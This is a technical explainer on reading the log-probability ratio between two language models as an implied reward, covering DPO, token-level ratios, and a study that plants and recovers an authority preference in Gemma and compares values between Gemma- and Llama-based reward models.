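# Reading the difference between two language models as an implied reward function

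## How two models define a reward

An implied reward, which most papers call an "implicit reward", is a score for a piece of text, computed from two language models. It is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that the second model gives the text and the probability that the first model gives it. The score is a reward in the sense used in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trying to collect reward. If a developer trained the first model to earn as much of this reward as possible, with a penalty for drifting from where it started, the best possible result would be the second model. A researcher can therefore read the difference between the two models as a training goal.

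The implied reward is hypothetical. If the second model's developers did not follow the assumed training process, they may have used a quite different reward, or none at all.

### Tokens, log-probabilities and reward models

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A further step turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. To produce a response, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. *Q-SFT* (2024) describes this process in terms of reinforcement learning. The text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the model is a policy, which is a rule that gives each action a probability in each state.

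A language model gives a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ with probability $\pi(y|x)$. This is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it, and it is tiny for a long response. Researchers work with its natural logarithm, the log-probability, because logarithms turn products into sums. The log-probability ratio of two models is the second model's log-probability for a response minus the first's. A value of 0.69 means that the second model is twice as likely to give the response, −0.69 means half as likely, and 2.3 means ten times as likely.

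Developers first train a model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is any further training after that, usually on much less data. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes the standard recipe for aligning a model with human preferences. It begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate good example responses. The developers then build a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number $r(x,y)$. People compare pairs of responses, and the developers fit the network so that the response people chose tends to get the higher number. The usual link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

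$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The probability that people choose one response over another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, people choose each response half the time. If one reward is higher by 1, they choose that response about 73% of the time.

Last comes reinforcement learning. The developers train the SFT model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, but they hold it close to where it began. The starting point is the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For each prompt, training looks for the policy that maximizes

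$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward over responses drawn from the policy. The second contains the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses drawn from $\pi$, so the log-probability ratio is already part of the training objective. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes differences from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: a reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty a policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

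### The best policy under a KL penalty

This problem has an exact solution. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues derive it in an appendix, and the steps take only a few lines. Writing out the KL divergence puts everything under one average:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximization into a minimization:

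$$\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right]$$

Since $r/\beta$ is the logarithm of $\exp(r/\beta)$, it can move inside the fraction:

$$\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}\right]$$

This looks like a KL divergence between $\pi$ and whatever stands in the denominator, except that the denominator does not add up to one over all responses. Its sum is

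$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

a number that depends on the prompt, the reference model and the reward, but not on the policy $\pi$. Dividing the denominator by $Z(x)$ makes it a proper probability distribution:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The quantity to minimize is now $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. Training does not change $\log Z(x)$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

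The optimal policy's probability for each response is the reference model's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the reward, and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Modest differences in reward shift these probabilities a lot when $\beta$ is small and hardly at all when it is large. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) and *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) both treat this as Bayesian updating. The second paper identifies the reference model as the prior, $\exp(r/\beta)$ as the evidence, and the optimal policy as the posterior.

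The derivation assumes the policy can be any distribution, but a real network after a finite training run only approximates the optimum. The derivation also assumes the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability, because no finite reward can raise a probability of zero. Language models ordinarily meet this condition because the softmax that converts logits to probabilities never returns exactly zero.

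### From the policy back to the reward

The formula also works in the other direction. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\big[\log\pi^*(y|x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big] + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The first term is $\beta$ times the log of the probability ratio between the trained model and its reference. The second is the same for every response to a given prompt. Computing it directly would require summing over every possible response, and that sum includes the reward, which someone with only the two models does not know.

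Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues treat two rewards as equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. They proved that equivalent rewards predict the same human choices and lead to the same optimal policy, so the constant affects neither. They also proved that, for a fixed $\beta$ and reference model, each family of equivalent rewards has exactly one member equal to $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ with no added constant. However, implied rewards can't be compared between prompts, because each prompt has its own $Z(x)$. If an answer to one question has an implied reward of 2 and an answer to another has an implied reward of 1, the original reward was not necessarily higher for the first.

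The inversion works however the second model was produced. Any two models $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ that can produce the same responses define a reward $r = \beta\log(\pi_2/\pi_1)$. Then $\pi_1\exp(r/\beta)$ equals $\pi_2$, which already sums to one, so $Z(x) = 1$ and the optimum is $\pi_2$. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) made this point in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* for any fine-tuned model and the pre-trained model it came from. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) stated it in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* for any pair of models, under mild conditions.

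The identity holds for every pair of models, even two from different companies that share no training run, so the existence of an implied reward is not evidence about what anyone optimized. That evidence has to come from which texts receive high and low rewards.

Mitchell and colleagues also showed that such a reward can carry over to a different model. They added the log-probability ratio between a small chat model and its base model, token by token, to the log-probabilities of a much larger base model. With Meta's Llama 2 family, for instance, they combined the 70-billion-parameter base model with the change that fine-tuning had made to the 7-billion-parameter model. Averaged over three model families and two sets of prompts, the combination closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between the small and large fine-tuned models, as judged by GPT-4.

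A more recent use is on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes text and learns to match a teacher model's probabilities on it. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, showed that this is a form of KL-regularized reinforcement learning in which the reward is $\log(\pi_{\text{teacher}}/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and $\beta$ is 1. The teacher need not be derived from the reference model or match it in size. *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (2026) does the same algebra for a single next token.

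### A worked example

Suppose a prompt asks for the greatest thing in the world, in one word, and only three answers are possible.

| Answer | Reference model | Tuned model | Tuned ÷ reference | Log-probability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Love | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| Freedom | 0.30 | 0.60 | 2.00 | +0.69 |
| Money | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.75 | −0.29 |

With $\beta = 1$, the last column is the implied reward. Exponentiating the rewards gives back 0.50, 2.00 and 0.75. Multiplying these by the reference probabilities recovers the tuned model's probabilities, 0.25, 0.60 and 0.15, which sum to one without normalization.

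Other policies do worse than the tuned model once the KL penalty is subtracted from this reward. The tuned model has an average reward of 0.20 and a KL penalty of 0.20, for a net of zero. The reference model has no penalty, but its average reward is −0.20. A model that always answered "Freedom" would have a reward of 0.69 and a penalty of 1.20, for a net of −0.51.

Adding 5 to all three rewards multiplies each product by $e^5$, about 148. Their sum grows by the same factor, so dividing by it still gives 0.25, 0.60 and 0.15. The two models are therefore equally compatible with a reward function that gives Money −0.29 and one that gives it 4.71. A negative implied reward means only that the second model gives the answer less often than the first. The original reward for that answer may have been positive.

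The scale of the reward is also arbitrary. Multiplying every reward and the penalty strength $\beta$ by 10 leaves the tuned model unchanged, since only $r/\beta$ enters the formula. The choice of $\beta$ does matter when converting implied rewards into predicted human choices. With $\beta = 1$, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that people choose Freedom over Love 80% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, it predicts 53%, though the order of the answers stays the same.

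Scaling the rewards without changing $\beta$ does change the result. Doubling them at $\beta = 1$ gives Love 0.09, Freedom 0.83 and Money 0.08, which moves the model further in the direction that tuning had already moved it. Yang and colleagues trained students this way on mathematics and programming, scaling the reward by a factor above 1, and found that they consistently outperformed students trained by ordinary distillation. In one setting, the student outperformed its teachers. *$D^2$-OPD* (2026) builds on the same relation, in which a factor of 1 recovers the teacher and larger factors go beyond it.

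### Inverse reinforcement learning and DPO

The problem of inferring a reward from behavior is older than language models. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) gave three algorithms for it and identified a central difficulty they named degeneracy, which is that many different rewards can make the same behavior optimal. In the extreme case, a constant reward makes all behavior optimal and so fits any observation.

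In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) explain why the classical version of the problem is so hard. An ideal agent without a penalty typically takes the single best action every time, so an observer learns which action is best and almost nothing about the rest. If a model always answered "Freedom", an observer could not rank Love and Money. The paper studies agents under entropy regularization, which amounts to a KL penalty with a reference policy that treats all actions alike. Such an agent takes every action with some probability, and the probabilities give information about how much better one action is than another. The paper also works out how much about the rewards remains undetermined. In the example there are three unknown rewards, but the three probabilities must add up to one, so they contain only two independent numbers. The one number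 left undetermined is the constant for the prompt.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2023, made the inverted formula into a way of training. They put the expression for the reward into the Bradley-Terry model. The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears in both rewards and cancels, which leaves

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_1) - \rho(y_2)]\big), \qquad \rho(y) = \log\pi(y|x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$$

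Here $\rho(y)$ is the log-probability ratio of a response, so the formula depends only on $\beta$ and the two models' probabilities. The developer adjusts $\pi$ to make the formula predict the human choices in the data as well as possible, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat the reference summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

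The implied reward of a DPO-trained model is more than hypothetical, because training fitted it to human choices. RLHF Book's *Lecture 6* describes the optimal policy and the reward model as "two views of the same object". Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) used models in both roles in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*. They had DPO-trained models write new responses, ranked the responses by the models' own implied rewards, and ran DPO again on the rankings. The models' win rates rose by more than 8 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2, a test that compares chat models. This result doesn't establish how accurately implied rewards judge answers in general, and the title of a 2025 paper, *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, suggests they may do so poorly.

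### Reversing, chaining and adding ratios

Swapping the two models flips the sign of every log ratio, since $\log(\pi_1/\pi_2) = -\log(\pi_2/\pi_1)$. The reward that would turn the tuned model in the example back into the reference model is +0.69 for Love, −0.69 for Freedom and +0.29 for Money. One ranked list therefore covers both directions, with the responses that are relatively more likely under the second model at the top and those relatively more likely under the first at the bottom.

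Log-probability ratios also add along a chain of models. Suppose further training produces a third model that answers Love with probability 0.05, Freedom with 0.80 and Money with 0.15. The log ratios from the second model to the third are −1.61, +0.29 and 0. Adding them to the log ratios from the first to the second gives −2.30, +0.98 and −0.29, the same values as comparing the first and third models directly, because the second model's probabilities cancel. A researcher with all the intermediate versions can therefore split the change from a pre-trained model to a finished assistant into the part from SFT and the part from reinforcement learning. The rewards in their original units do not add this way if the stages used different values of $\beta$.

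The log ratios cannot all be positive, because a model that makes some responses more likely must make others less likely. Their average over the reference model's own responses is negative whenever the two models differ, and it is −0.20 in the example. *From $r$ to $Q^*$* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) uses this fact to explain why DPO, after SFT on the responses that people chose, often makes both the chosen and the rejected responses less probable, even as the gap between them widens. If the reference model has learned to write like the chosen responses, the implied rewards of those responses must fall on average as the policy moves away from the reference model.

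The ratio for a whole response is the sum of the ratios for its tokens, because log-probabilities add:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} = \sum_t \big[\log\pi(y_t|s_t) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t|s_t)\big]$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $s_t$ is the prompt together with the tokens before that position. Longer responses have more terms in the sum, which matters when comparing responses of different lengths. When Chen and colleagues picked the responses with the highest and lowest implied rewards, the highest-reward responses were on average 1,031 characters longer. They attributed this bias mainly to human raters' preference for long answers and subtracted a length penalty before using the rankings.

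### What a single token's ratio measures

Since every token comes with its own ratio, it is tempting to treat that number as the reward for the token. It is something else. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues treated each token as a separate decision, with $s_t$ for the text so far and $a_t$ for the next token, and found that at the optimum

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t|s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

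$V^*(s)$ is the value of a partial text, meaning the expected reward from that point to the end under the optimal policy, minus the expected KL penalties along the way. The right-hand side is what reinforcement learning calls the advantage of an action, which measures how much the action improves on the value just before it. Here it is the reward for the token plus the change in $V^*$ that the token causes.

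For example, suppose a response is either "Love", or "Free" followed by "dom" or "bie". The reference model starts with "Love" or "Free" equally often, and after "Free" it picks the two endings equally often. The reward, given only once the response is complete, is $\log 3$ (about 1.10) for "Freedom" and zero for the other two. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy answers "Freedom" half the time, "Love" a third of the time and "Freebie" a sixth of the time.

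The probability of "Free" as the first token has risen from 1/2 to 2/3, a log ratio of +0.288, although the token itself receives no reward. Its ratio is positive because it can lead to "Freedom". The ending "dom" has a log ratio of +0.405, which brings the total for "Freedom" to 0.693. The ending "bie" has a log ratio of −0.693 because it rules out "Freedom", even though it receives no less reward than "Free" did. The total for "Freebie" is therefore −0.405, the same as for "Love", which has the same reward. The totals for whole responses recover the true differences in reward, but it would be misleading to read a single token's ratio as its reward.

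In the sum over a response, the values cancel in pairs, leaving only $V^*(s_0)$, the value of the bare prompt, which is the familiar $\beta\log Z(x)$. They do not cancel for individual tokens. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues note that adding $\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ to every token's reward, for any function $\Phi$ of the partial text, leaves the optimal policy unchanged. There is therefore an unknown number for every partial text instead of one per prompt. Cao and colleagues prove a matching result for agents in general. The policy does not constrain the value function at all, so an observer cannot separate immediate reward from preferences over future states. They show that observing behavior under the same reward in a sufficiently different environment would determine the reward up to a constant. Text generation offers little such variation, because the environment always just appends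 the chosen token to the text.

Token ratios can still be informative. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO on human choices between whole summaries. They then took a correct summary of a Reddit post about a job interview and planted two mistakes in it, changing an offer of 38k to 250k and an entry-level position to a management position. When they colored each token by its ratio, both mistakes stood out and the other tokens barely changed, even though the training data did not mark which words in a summary were wrong. They present this as a qualitative illustration and do not measure how often the method finds an error.

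The meaning of a one-word answer's ratio depends on what can follow the word. If the response ends there, as in the Love, Freedom and Money example, no later reward is possible, so the ratio reflects the reward for that response alone. If the token could also begin a longer answer, its ratio includes the value of the continuations.

### Differences in notation

Papers define $\beta$ differently, so a formula copied from one into another can give a wrong number. Usually $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty, and the reward is $\beta$ times the log-probability ratio, plus the constant. Christian and colleagues instead write $\exp(\beta r)$ and weight the penalty by $1/\beta$. Their $\beta$ is the inverse of the usual one, so they should divide the log-probability ratio by it, but they multiply. At $\beta = 10$, a log-probability ratio of 0.69 should correspond to a reward of 0.069, and their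 formula gives 6.9. The ranking of responses is still correct because $\beta$ is positive, but the scale is off by a factor of $\beta^2$. They report a different quantity, the mixture-weighted log ratio (MWLR), which is the log-probability ratio of a token times the average probability that the two models give it. This weighting keeps tokens that neither model would ever produce from getting extreme scores. MWLR contains no $\beta$, so the error does not affect those scores.

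The notation in other papers can mislead in smaller ways. In a recap of DPO, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues leave $\beta$ out of the exponent and write $-Z(x)$ where the derivation gives $+\beta\log Z(x)$. The term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so their loss function is unaffected. Mitchell and colleagues first put $\beta$ in front of the ratio and then drop it, which amounts to setting it to 1. Yang and colleagues multiply the reward by $\lambda$ instead of weighting the penalty, so their $\lambda$ corresponds to $1/\beta$.

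## Recovering a planted preference for authority

Any two models define an implied reward, so researchers need a way to check whether its highest-scoring responses reflect what training changed. Christian and colleagues tested this by training a copy of Gemma 2 2B, a small chat model from Google, to answer questions about the best thing in the world with words about authority. They then checked whether comparing the copy with the original would recover those words.

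### How the researchers planted the preference

The ten words were respect, authority, tradition, honor, obedience, permission, hierarchy, leadership, duty and compliance. They come from the second Moral Foundations Dictionary (MFD2), a set of word lists on authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity that psychologists use to study moral language. Each word is a single token in Gemma's vocabulary.

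The prompts were variations on "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Three adjectives (greatest, best, most good), three endings (ever, of all time, in the world) and three ways of asking for a short answer make 27 versions. Christian and colleagues used 18 of these for training and kept the other nine for testing, then added 18 further variations to the training set. Pairing each of the 36 training prompts with each of the ten words gave 360 examples.

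The training was supervised fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small number of additional ones. It made 50 passes through the examples. The resulting model answered every held-out prompt with one of the ten words.

The researchers compared the two models using exhaustive token search, which *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) introduced for explicit reward models. The method scores every token in the vocabulary as a one-token answer to a prompt, then ranks the tokens. A reward model has to process each candidate answer separately, but a language model gives the probabilities of all next tokens in one run. If the score works, the ten planted words should fill the top ten places.

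### The trouble with improbable tokens

The log-probability ratio is the implied reward itself, but ranking tokens by it can, in practice, fill the top of the list with tokens that both models almost never produce. Suppose one such token rises from a probability of $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-9}$, while a planted word rises from 0.01 to 0.4. The rare token becomes 1,000 times more likely, a log ratio of 6.9, while the planted word becomes 40 times more likely, a log ratio of 3.7. The rare token therefore ranks higher, even though the second model would produce it in only about one in a billion answers.

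Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, explain why models give such tokens any probability. During training, a model's loss on each token is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave that token, so the loss goes to infinity as the probability approaches zero. The model avoids very large losses by leaving a little probability on every token. Hewitt and colleagues treat a language model as a mixture of the true distribution and a nearly uniform one, which they acknowledge is an idealization.

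Training barely constrains the exact size of these tiny probabilities, because the difference between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-12}$ hardly affects the loss for a token that almost never occurs. Two models can easily differ by a factor of 1,000 on such a token for no interesting reason, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens or more, they will differ that much on some tokens.

Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, encountered the same problem when generating text. Their method chooses tokens to which a large language model assigns much higher probability than a small one does. The difference, $\log p_{\text{large}} - \log p_{\text{small}}$, is the implied reward, with $\beta = 1$, that would turn the small model into the large one, though they do not call it a reward. In one context where "1961" was a correct continuation, the token with the highest log ratio in the vocabulary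 was "NetMessage", at 10.6. Its probability was $3 \times 10^{-9}$ under the large model and $8 \times 10^{-14}$ under the small one.

Li and colleagues solved this by considering only tokens at least a tenth as probable as the large model's top choice. This works well for writing text, but when used to compare models, it excludes any token that the second model has stopped using, however common that token was under the first.

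Using one model's log-probabilities without subtracting anything causes the opposite problem. Christian, Kirk and colleagues found that words such as "The" and "A" ranked high on many of those lists because they often begin an answer.

### Eight ways to score a token

Christian and colleagues compared eight scores. In the table, $p_1$ is a token's probability under the original Gemma and $p_2$ is its probability under the authority-trained copy. The last three columns show each score for invented examples of two useless tokens and one planted word.

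| Score | Formula | $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-9}$ | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-6}$ | 0.01 to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw log ratio (LLR) | $\log p_2 - \log p_1$ | 6.9 | 4.6 | 3.7 |
| Capped at −20 (LR-20) | $\max(\log p_2, -20) - \max(\log p_1, -20)$ | 0 | 4.6 | 3.7 |
| Capped at −10 (LR-10) | $\max(\log p_2, -10) - \max(\log p_1, -10)$ | 0 | 0 | 3.7 |
| Weighted by the original (p1LR) | $p_1(\log p_2 - \log p_1)$ | $7 \times 10^{-12}$ | $5 \times 10^{-8}$ | 0.04 |
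| Weighted by the copy (p2LR) | $p_2(\log p_2 - \log p_1)$ | $7 \times 10^{-9}$ | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 1.48 |
| Mixture-weighted (MWLR) | $\tfrac{1}{2}(p_1 + p_2)(\log p_2 - \log p_1)$ | $3 \times 10^{-9}$ | $2 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.76 |
| Geometric mean-weighted (GMLR) | $\sqrt{p_1 p_2}\,(\log p_2 - \log p_1)$ | $2 \times 10^{-10}$ | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.23 |
| Jensen-Shannon (JSLR) | $\tfrac{1}{2}\big(p_2 \log\tfrac{p_2}{m} - p_1 \log\tfrac{p_1}{m}\big)$, with $m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p_1 + p_2)$ | $3 \times 10^{-10}$ | $4 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.15 |

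The capped scores replace every log-probability below the cap with the cap itself. A cap of −20 corresponds to a probability of about $2 \times 10^{-9}$, which is too low to affect the second useless token. A cap of −10 corresponds to about 1 in 22,000 and affects both tokens.

All five weighted scores rank the planted word far above the useless tokens, but two of them can underrate a word that was very unlikely before training. Suppose training raises the probability of "compliance" from $10^{-8}$ to 0.1, while an unrelated token drifts from 0.001 to 0.002. Weighting by the original probability gives "compliance" a score near zero, so the unrelated token ranks higher. The geometric mean also ranks the unrelated token higher, with scores of about 0.0005 for "compliance" and 0.001 for the other token. MWLR ranks "compliance" higher, with scores of 0.8 and 0.001.

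### Which scores found the words

The results depended partly on the chat template, the fixed markers that developers place around a user's message and the model's reply. When the test used the same template as the training, four of the eight scores (LR-10, p2LR, MWLR and JSLR) ranked all ten planted words in their top ten. Without a matching template, p2LR and MWLR tied for best. Christian and colleagues write in the main text that MWLR outperformed every other score, but according to their appendix, p2LR matched it in both cases.

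They chose MWLR over p2LR because MWLR is antisymmetric, like the raw log ratio, so swapping the two models changes only its sign. Swapping the models turns p2LR into the negative of p1LR, which ranks the tokens differently.

This matters most at the bottom of the list, where a researcher would look for answers that training discouraged. Under p2LR, a token that falls from 0.4 to 0.2 scores −0.14, while one that falls from 0.4 to 0.01 scores only −0.04. The second token's probability fell much further, but its score is closer to zero because its weight shrank with its probability. MWLR ranks the two tokens correctly, with scores of −0.21 and −0.76.

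Christian and colleagues also averaged the MWLR scores over each of the ten MFD2 lists, which separate virtues from vices for each of the five moral concerns. Only the list of authority virtues had an average different from zero. This suggests that the score responds to the planted change and not to moral words in general. However, MWLR would also be close to zero for a loyalty word that became 100 times more likely but remained very rare. The result therefore shows that the other words did not become common answers, but not how much their log ratios changed.

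### What the weighting gives up

The mixture-weighted score is easier to use than the implied reward, but it is not the same quantity. In the earlier example with three possible answers, the reference model gives Love, Freedom and Money probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and the tuned model gives them 0.25, 0.60 and 0.15. Their MWLR scores are −0.26, +0.31 and −0.05. Training the reference model on those scores as rewards, with $\beta = 1$, would produce probabilities of 0.39, 0.42 and 0.19, well short of the tuned model's. No other value of $\beta$ would reproduce the tuned model, because the differences between the scores are not proportional to the differences between the implied rewards.

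MWLR scores also don't add up along a chain of models. In the earlier example, a third model answers Love with probability 0.05. The MWLR for Love is −0.26 from the first model to the second and −0.24 from the second to the third, which sum to −0.50, but comparing the first and third models directly gives −0.63. MWLR therefore can't be used to divide a change exactly between two stages of training, while the raw log ratio can.

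Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt makes no difference to an implied reward, but it does affect a weighted one. For example, adding 5 to all three log ratios before weighting them would put Money at the bottom of the list instead of Love. MWLR therefore needs normalized log-probabilities rather than differences in logits, which are off by a constant for each prompt.

Summing MWLR over the whole vocabulary gives

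$$\sum_y \tfrac{1}{2}(p_1 + p_2)\log\frac{p_2}{p_1} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(p_2\,\|\,p_1) - D_{\text{KL}}(p_1\,\|\,p_2)\big]$$

The $p_2$ half of the weight produces one KL divergence and the $p_1$ half produces the negative of the other, so the sum of the scores does not measure how different the models are. In the three-answer example, both divergences are about 0.20, but the scores sum to 0.002.

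MWLR's most serious drawback for finding dangerous behavior is that it gives rare answers little weight. If training makes a harmful answer 100 times more likely, from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-4}$, its MWLR is 0.0002. A common answer whose probability rises from 0.50 to 0.52 gets 0.02, more than 80 times as much. Long answers also get little weight because their probabilities are so low. If each token of a 100-token answer has a probability of 0.5, the whole answer has a probability, and therefore a weight, of about $10^{-30}$.

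Low-probability tokens can also contain useful information. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) keep these tokens and count how often each one is among those whose logits rose most, over thousands of positions in ordinary text. They compare logits and do not describe the result as a reward. But a logit difference equals the log-probability ratio plus a constant shared by all tokens at that position, so the implied reward ranks the tokens identically. A chance increase at one position adds little to a token's count, while a token that fine-tuning consistently favors accumulates a high count. Averaging the logit differences, or taking their median, gave noisy or null results. Repeated measurement is therefore an alternative to weighting by probability, although it needs many contexts, whereas Christian and colleagues used one short question at a time.

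### How hard the test was

The trained model answered every test question with an authority word, so anyone could have found the planted preference by asking it a few questions. The eight scores omit the simplest baseline, ranking tokens by their probability under the trained model alone. If that model split its answers evenly among the ten words, this baseline would find all ten without the original Gemma. The test gives good reason to reject the scores that fail even in this easy case, but it is weaker evidence that MWLR would succeed in a hard one.

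Other research suggests that narrow training of this kind is unusually easy to detect. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models fine-tuned to have known traits. They compared activations, the internal values a model computes as it processes text, so their method does not involve an implied reward. Differences on the first few tokens of random web text were enough to reveal the subject of the fine-tuning. They suspect that overfitting to examples with a shared theme causes these traces, and mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed them. The data used to plant the preference for authority had ten distinct answers, one theme and no unrelated text, and the model went through it 50 times. Christian and colleagues do not report results for a weaker preference or more varied data.

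The test prompts were also close rewordings of the training prompts. The experiment covers one model and one planted value. The confidence intervals for the number of recovered words reflect variation among the nine prompts, and those for the average MWLR scores reflect variation among the words on each list. Neither set of intervals shows how much the results would vary across repeated training runs.

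The test also could not show whether a score measures the strength of a preference, because all ten words appeared equally often in the training data. Reinforcement learning with an equal reward for each word would, at the optimum, have multiplied their probabilities by the same factor and so given them equal log ratios. Supervised training pushes the words toward equal probabilities, so the log ratio is largest for the word that was least likely before training. The implied reward could therefore be much higher for "compliance" than for "respect", even though both appeared equally often.

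The method also looks only at one-word answers, so it could miss a model that has learned to recommend following orders without favoring any single word on the list. Christian, Kirk and colleagues searched for high-scoring answers of several tokens and found patterns like those for single tokens, but they studied explicit reward models, not pairs of language models.

Christian and colleagues then used MWLR to compare Gemma with Meta's Llama models. The authority-trained copy differed from the original by one short round of fine-tuning, and the researchers knew which ten words to expect. Gemma and Llama, however, were pretrained separately and have different vocabularies, and there is no list of correct answers to check the scores against.

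## Gemma and Llama: different values and what reward models inherit

Christian and colleagues developed the mixture-weighted score to explain an odd result from explicit reward models. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, by Christian, Kirk and colleagues, had used ten open reward models to score every token in their vocabularies as a response to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Two of the models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data, but one started from Gemma 2 2B and the other from Llama 3.2 3B. "LOVE" scored highest of about 256,000 tokens in the Gemma-based model, while "freedom" scored highest of about 128,000 in the Llama-based model, with "LOVE" fourth.

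Developers usually make a reward model by training an existing language model further on human choices. Since these two had the same data, the difference presumably came from the language models they started as. Christian and colleagues tested this by measuring the difference across more reward models and prompts, looking for it in the underlying language models, and then training new reward models to see whether it remained after training.

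### Ten reward models and two word lists

Psychologists use the terms agency and communion, or the "Big Two", for two broad themes in what people care about. Agency concerns a person's own goals, with words such as freedom, success and ability. Communion concerns ties to other people, with words such as love, family and friendship. Christian and colleagues started from a validated dictionary of such words. They completed its word stems by hand, turning "achiev\*" into words such as achieve and achievement, because an automatic search would have turned "win\*" into winter. The final list had 963 words, 162 of them nouns.

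They then gave the ten reward models 54 prompts. Half were versions of the question about the greatest thing, and half asked for the worst thing instead. For each model and prompt, they took the median rank of the agency words and of the communion words. (The main text puts the number of words at 263, while the appendix indicates that this analysis used the 162 nouns.)

On the positive prompts, reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma did, and communion words lower. On the negative prompts, both differences reversed. The group averages differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d). With a gap of that size between two bell curves, a random draw from the higher group is higher than one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

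The reversal is the best reason to interpret the result as a difference in values. If the Llama group gave higher scores to agency words in any context, those words would also have ranked higher as answers to the question about the worst thing. The evidence is weaker for the five moral concerns in the MFD2 word lists. On positive prompts, the Llama group ranked authority and fairness words higher, and the Gemma group ranked care, loyalty and sanctity words higher, but only the difference for care clearly reversed on negative prompts. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so they may reflect a tendency to score those words higher regardless of the question.

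The difference is also relative, because communion words outnumbered agency words on average among the ten highest-scoring tokens in both groups. The Gemma group averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while the Llama group averaged 3.67 and 2.33.

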